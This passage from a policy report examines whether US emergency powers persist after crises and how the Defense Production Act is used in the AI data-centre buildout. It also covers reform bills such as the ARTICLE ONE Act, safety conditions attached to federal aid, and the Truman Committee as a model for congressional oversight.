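The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in a 1987 book that governments usually give back only some of the powers they take in an emergency. He compared the growth of the American government to a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. In his account, officials take control of more economic decisions during a war or depression, and the government remains larger afterward than it would have been without the crisis.

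Higgs thought this happened partly because agencies and legal precedents survive, but mainly because people get used to the government's new role. Officials also have a reason to prefer orders to taxes, since voters notice the cost of an order less. For example, customers pay for the Energy Department's orders to coal plants through their electricity bills. In the Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs adds that opportunists inside and outside government create the ratchet by using each stage of a crisis for their own ends.

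The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Accommodating emergencies* (2003) that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that would let executive power rise but keep it from falling. They thought long-term changes in technology and population explained the growth of presidential power better than repeated emergencies did. They also pointed to a trend in the opposite direction, the growth of individual rights.

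Posner and Vermeule (2004) argued in *Emergencies and Political Change* that emergencies can break up a bad status quo, and that the results are often good. Their examples included the end of slavery during the Civil War, and Social Security and labor regulation after the Great Depression. By the same reasoning, an AI emergency could produce the national safety law that Congress has not passed in ordinary times.

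Statistics do not settle the disagreement. *Crises and government* (2018) tested Higgs's idea and found that government tends to be larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten. But a currency crisis differs from an electricity shortage, and a government can spend more without gaining new authority to give orders.

A more specific reason to expect emergency powers to last is that, under American law, a president can declare a national emergency alone and veto Congress's attempt to end it. This is close to the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, adds that Congress has rarely stopped a president afterward, partly because emergency actions are often politically harder to stop once they have begun.

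Posner (2020) moved closer to this view during the pandemic. In March 2020, he wrote in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition* that his earlier optimism about presidential government was harder to sustain under Trump. He described a system in which every crisis leaves behind new laws and constitutional understandings that strengthen the president in normal times. He thought the United States was moving toward such a system but had not fully reached it.

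The history of the Defense Production Act partly supports both sides. Congress let most of its original titles expire in 1953, but the rest became what Grabow calls "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

### From power plants to models

Even if emergency powers tend to last, using them for power plants may not lead to using them on AI models. The order of events counts against a simple version of the precedent argument, because Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on AI models in 2023, more than a year before Trump declared the energy emergency. When defense officials threatened Anthropic with the same Act in February 2026, they already had precedents from decades of military orders and the pandemic, so they did not need one from the electricity grid.

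Export controls are a better example of a power that outlasted an emergency and was later used on an AI model. A declared emergency kept most civilian controls in force until 2018, and the Commerce Department used such controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But these controls had existed in ordinary law before the emergency, so the emergency mainly preserved them.

Judges also pushed back in 2026 by rejecting Trump's emergency tariffs and the first order to the Campbell coal plant. Both rulings make it riskier for a president to stretch a general emergency law to cover AI models. Bradley (2013) describes the worry that using a power in an emergency could set a precedent that distorts the law in normal times, but a court that rejects the power sets a precedent against the president.

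Another objection is that a strong executive could be good for AI safety. If a developer discovered that a model was helping people attack hospitals, a president might be able to act within hours, while Congress would need weeks or months. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed how directly federal officials can act.

An AI disaster would probably lead to new presidential powers in any case. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule found that Congress gave the executive large new powers after the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and that politics explained this better than legal limits did. If they are right, presidential actions on coal plants in 2025 will have little influence on how Congress responds to a serious AI accident.

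A strong executive can act against safety as well as for it. In 2026 the same administration threatened to force Anthropic to remove restrictions from its models and, less than four months later, made the company withdraw two models that officials considered dangerous. A president who can act quickly is useful in an emergency, but whether models become safer depends on what that president wants and whether anyone can correct a mistake.

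### A government that depends on the buildout

The dependence argument is that officials who have invested money and prestige in AI infrastructure will hesitate to restrain the companies that use it. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar concern.

The federal government has not put enough money into AI infrastructure to have a lender's stake in its success. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center typically costs about $30 billion. All the Defense Production Act awards that the Energy Department had announced by late October 2026 total less than 3 percent of that.

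The wider economy depends much more on the buildout. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of American economic output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, and became a leading source of growth in private investment. A president who ordered a long halt to frontier training could expect job losses and falling share prices. But private companies could have created this pressure against a halt without emergency powers, so those powers are responsible for only part of it.

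Officials who depend on an industry can become reluctant to restrict it. Umatilla, Oregon, fought the governor's pause on data center permits partly to protect its tax revenue. In the meatpacking case, federal officials who had called an industry essential pressed its plants to reopen during an outbreak. Both examples concern oversight of physical sites, though, and an official who wants a data center finished may still be willing to restrict a model.

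In June 2026, officials got Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to new models while Trump was strongly promoting data center construction, which suggests that the government can do both. But those restrictions were short, and the data centers could still do other work. A long ban on training would be a harder test, especially at a campus like Portsmouth, where the federal government is the landlord and an idle data center could leave the government's tenant unable to pay its debts.

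## Ways to keep emergency powers under review

Officials who depend on the AI buildout are poorly placed to decide when an emergency should end. Most reform proposals would give Congress more say in that decision, either by making emergencies expire unless Congress approves them or by changing the Defense Production Act (DPA). These bills concern what presidents may do, so to influence how developers handle their models, the government would have to attach safety terms to the help it gives developers.

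### Emergencies that expire without a vote

Today a president can renew an emergency without Congress's approval and veto a resolution to end it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would instead end after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The president would have no reason to veto that resolution, since a veto would end the emergency.

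Congress would vote on the powers as well as the emergency, and could strike individual powers from the president's list. Senate debate would be limited to 14 hours, so a minority could not filibuster the vote. If Congress refused to approve the emergency, the president could not declare another one over the same circumstances for the rest of the term.

Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on August 20, 2026, according to Cohen's office (*Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). A Senate committee approved an earlier version 12 to 2 in July 2019, according to the watchdog group POGO (*Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*), and a House committee approved another in September 2024. Neither version became law. Cohen also has a stricter House bill, the *National Emergencies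 Reform Act of 2025*.

| | Current law | ARTICLE ONE Act | National Emergencies Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | None required | Approval within 30 days | Approval within 20 working days of each house |
| Renewal | President alone, every year | Vote every year | Vote every year, with a five-year maximum |
| Use of powers | President names them | Congress can strike some | Only to address the declared emergency |
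| Reports to Congress | Spending, every six months | Spending and actions, every six months | Status and actions, every three months |
| Sanctions emergencies | Same rules | Exempt | Exempt |

The ARTICLE ONE Act would have made the most difference to the border wall emergency of 2019. Within a month of the declaration, both houses voted to end the emergency, so they would have been very unlikely to approve it. Without their approval, it would have expired in mid-March. The Pentagon did not release military construction money for the wall until September. Trump could still have built part of the wall with funds that did not require an emergency declaration.

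The energy emergency would probably have survived under the bill. Its 30 days would have run out on February 19, 2025, a week before the Senate voted against ending it. The 202(c) orders to coal plants could have continued even if the emergency had ended, because they need no presidential declaration. But the bill requires approval for each new power, so Trump would probably have needed a separate vote by May 20, 2026, to keep using the emergency to waive the DPA's spending limits. That deadline would have come before the Energy Department announced its first large awards in June. Trump could have avoided the vote by using another DPA waiver, for severe shortfalls.

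The exemption for sanctions covers emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), including most of those in force and the August 2026 emergency over foreign grid equipment. Cohen complained in his press release that an emergency from Jimmy Carter's presidency was still in effect. That emergency, which concerns Iran, relies on IEEPA, so his bill would not affect it.

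Investors might instead object that the ARTICLE ONE Act would also terminate contracts officials had made under emergency powers once the emergency ended. A lender would hesitate to finance a power plant that takes four years to build if a yearly vote could cancel a federal contract supporting it. That risk would discourage presidents from using emergency powers for long projects, but a cancellation could also leave a project half-built. Congress could let existing contracts run to completion.

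**Party loyalty.** A president whose party controls both houses would win most votes to approve an emergency under the ARTICLE ONE Act, as the 52 to 47 vote on the energy emergency suggests. But he would need a majority in each house, whereas now 34 senators can sustain his veto of a resolution to end an emergency. His allies also could not protect him by avoiding a vote, because the emergency would then expire. In March 2025, House leaders used a procedural rule to stop the clock on resolutions against Trump's tariff emergencies, which kept those emergencies in place.

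Some legislators vote against their own party's president. Twelve Republican senators opposed the border emergency in March 2019, and in October 2025 a Republican-controlled Senate voted to end the emergency declared to impose tariffs on Brazil. *Terminating the national emergency declared to impose duties*, a page on the unofficial tracker congress.wiki, lists no step for that resolution after its arrival in the House. The yearly votes might matter more than the first, because an election can change the majority.

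Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* argues that the 30 days preserve the president's flexibility when it is most useful, just after a sudden crisis. That is convincing for a storm or an attack. The 30 days would be less useful to a president who wanted several years of emergency construction, but Congress has time to pass an ordinary law for that.

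### Defining an emergency

Neither bill defines an emergency. Congress could add a test like the one the D.C. Circuit applied to section 202(c), requiring a specific risk of serious harm that calls for immediate action. The energy emergency would probably fail that test because the declaration rests largely on forecasts and long-term conditions. A definition would also give judges the standard they have lacked when asked to review a declaration.

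Experience with IEEPA suggests that a definition alone would do little. That law already requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents routinely repeat the phrase, and courts have almost never rejected their claims.

Judges have been more willing to ask whether a response addresses the threat. IEEPA requires emergency measures to "deal with" the threat, and in May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled that Trump's tariffs over drug trafficking did not. The Supreme Court later rejected the tariffs on the broader ground that IEEPA does not authorize any tariffs.

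Cohen's stricter bill would apply a similar test to the emergencies it covers. Opponents could then ask a judge how a coal export terminal in Oakland relieves a shortage of energy in the United States. The government could answer that Trump's declaration also mentions selling energy to allies, as Kranz points out. A vaguely worded declaration would still weaken the test.

The stricter bill would also bar a president from using emergency powers to fund anything for which Congress had withheld money since the events that prompted the emergency. That would have blocked much of the spending on the border wall but not the DPA energy awards, for which Congress had provided the $1 billion.

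### Changing the Defense Production Act

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress used the first renewal, in 1953, to drop four of the original titles. Short extensions can give members time to debate changes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), while long ones require less work.

The main proposal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the DPA to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, the Congressional Research Service reported. In June, House members drafted an amendment to add DPA changes to the annual defense policy bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

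| Subject | Limits the bill would add | Limits it would loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings | Only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency | None |
| Section 303 spending | No emergency waivers; yearly strategies and spending plans | Large awards would need notice to Congress, not an act of Congress |
| Definition of national defense | None | Adds public health emergencies |
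| Shares in companies | Government must hold less than 15 percent and sell when practical | None |
| Permits | None | President could waive "relevant regulations" for some projects |

The limit on priority ratings would have made the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic harder to carry out. Officials would have had to name a declared emergency and explain how removing limits on Claude would address it. But a president acting alone could declare a new emergency or cite an old one, such as the one presidents have renewed since September 11. Because the Defense Department routinely uses rated orders, it would have a strong reason to keep an old emergency in effect. This reform would work much better alongside the ARTICLE ONE Act.

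The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would also limit federal control of civilian distribution to one year, with 180-day extensions if the president reports to Congress.

The bill would abolish the rule that Congress must vote on spending above $50 million, along with the emergency waiver Trump used to avoid that rule. In return, Congress would get more information, because the department would have to give two committees written notice before committing more than $100 million. The department could still have promised $425 million to coal plants after giving that notice.

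The new reports would help outsiders track where the money goes. Officials would have to keep a public record of DPA actions, adopt anti-fraud procedures based on Government Accountability Office guidance, and testify to Congress after their annual report. The bill would also bar aid to companies in which the president, senior officials or their close relatives own at least a fifth of a class of shares.

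Reports under these rules would cover the actions that agencies took but not the applications they rejected, so they would not settle whether politics influenced the awards announced before the 2026 midterms. Congress could require agencies to report both. That requirement would matter beyond the Energy Department, because Trump gave Interior Secretary Doug Burgum similar authority in September, Roll Call reported.

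The permit waiver could weaken site oversight more than the reports strengthen supervision. It would let the president waive regulations to speed up permits for infrastructure needed to produce "critical technologies" or critical minerals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not say which regulations are relevant. A chip factory might qualify, and a developer could argue that a data center does too because it produces AI models.

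Others would narrow the definition of national defense. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that a shortage in one industry should not count unless it affects the defense of the whole country. On this view, Trump should not have used the DPA for meatpacking, and Biden should not have used it for baby formula in 2022 or to require reports on AI models. Trump's energy awards might still qualify, because the definition expressly includes energy production. Narrowing the definition could therefore remove a source of model oversight while leaving most help for power plants in place. Congress could keep that oversight by putting the reporting duty in an ordinary AI law.

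In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow is concerned that agencies rely mostly on grants and seldom use the Act's loans and purchase commitments. Loans may let the government supervise a project better than grants do, because it can release the money in stages and demand information until the loan is repaid.

Senators have also proposed closer supervision of the Pentagon's investments. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) describes plans to limit these stakes, create an oversight board and require briefings.

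### Safety terms for federal help

Congress can attach conditions to the financial support planned in Trump's data center order, as the AI Now Institute argues, but the type of bill affects how detailed those conditions can be. The $1 billion Defense Production Act fund came from a budget bill, which left little room for policy instructions. In an ordinary spending bill, Congress could have listed eligible projects and required companies to report on their models.

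The government could attach terms at three points:

- **Land.** The Energy Department could put terms like those in Biden's order into its leases without a new law.
- **Loans and grants.** Congress could make each payment depend on an outside audit of the developer's safety framework.
- **Priority ratings.** The department could ask for safety commitments before helping a developer get a turbine sooner. Congress would probably need to authorize this, because the present test concerns energy supplies and says nothing about AI models.

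At Portsmouth, officials could have required SB Energy to pass such terms on to OpenAI, its tenant. They could also have published the terms and specified that state AI laws still applied, so that a direct lease to a developer would not trigger the exception in California's SB 53. Officials could take the same steps with the planned lease at the Savannah River Site.

Developers may object that conditions slow construction, and experience with the CHIPS Act gives that objection some support. Companies seeking more than $150 million in subsidies had to submit plans for child care, among many other things, and the Commerce Department did not finalize its first manufacturing award until September 2024, two years after the law passed. Complicated negotiations and financial checks also took time, so the conditions explain only part of the delay.

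Terms that apply to AI models need not delay construction, because a developer can build while it arranges an evaluation, provided it meets the terms before training starts. However, designers have to plan some security protections for chips and model weights before construction. Publishing a short list of terms before companies bid would cause less delay than having officials negotiate the list for each project.

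### The Truman Committee

The Second World War is a test of whether Congress can supervise a rushed buildout without stopping it. In early 1941, Senator Harry Truman drove around Army construction sites and saw waste and idle workers. On March 1, nine months before Pearl Harbor, the Senate created a committee to investigate defense contracts, put Truman in charge, and gave him $15,000 to run it.

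Truman's investigators visited factories, followed up letters from workers and questioned executives under oath. They showed draft reports to the agencies and companies they criticized, who could then correct errors before publication. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the committee's reports while Truman was chairman. He stayed out of military strategy because he thought a similar committee had harmed the Union during the Civil War by interfering with its generals.

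In 1943 the Truman Committee reported that a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio was selling the Army defective aircraft engines. The Army at first denied it, but a military court later convicted three officers of neglecting their duty. The Army's inspectors had failed partly because they were under pressure to keep production moving. An agency that both promotes and checks AI infrastructure risks the same failure.

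The committee could expose a bad project but not cancel it. It concluded that the Army should never have started Canol, an oil pipeline and refinery in northwestern Canada that officials had approved in 1942 with little study. The War Department finished Canol anyway, at a cost of about $134 million, and closed it roughly a year after the oil began to flow.

Over three years the committee's budget grew to $360,000. A common estimate is that it saved $10 billion to $15 billion, but nobody can verify the figure because it depends on how much the government would otherwise have wasted. If the true figure were only $10 million, the committee would still have saved almost 28 times its budget. The committee continued until 1948, after Truman had become president.

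**Secrecy.** In June 1943, War Secretary Henry Stimson asked Truman to stop looking into a huge plant in Washington state, and Truman agreed. The plant was Hanford, which made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build an atomic bomb. Truman asked about the plant again in 1944, but Stimson refused to let an investigator in. Truman received a full briefing on the project only in April 1945, after he became president.

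Stimson had a good reason for secrecy during the war, but the secrecy continued long after the war ended. Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine in its first years, and people living nearby learned the extent of the releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of records. Truman's committee might not have discovered the releases, since it mostly studied wasteful spending and faulty production, but nobody independent of the project was in a position to look for them.

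Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secret work. A similar committee for AI could examine the government's unpublished testing framework, the Portsmouth lease and the rewritten reactor safety rules without revealing them to rivals.

The Joint Committee had access to secrets but was not a tough supervisor. Its members became some of nuclear power's strongest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Limiting how long members serve, as the Senate did with its intelligence committee until 2004, could reduce the risk that an AI committee's members become promoters of the industry they oversee.
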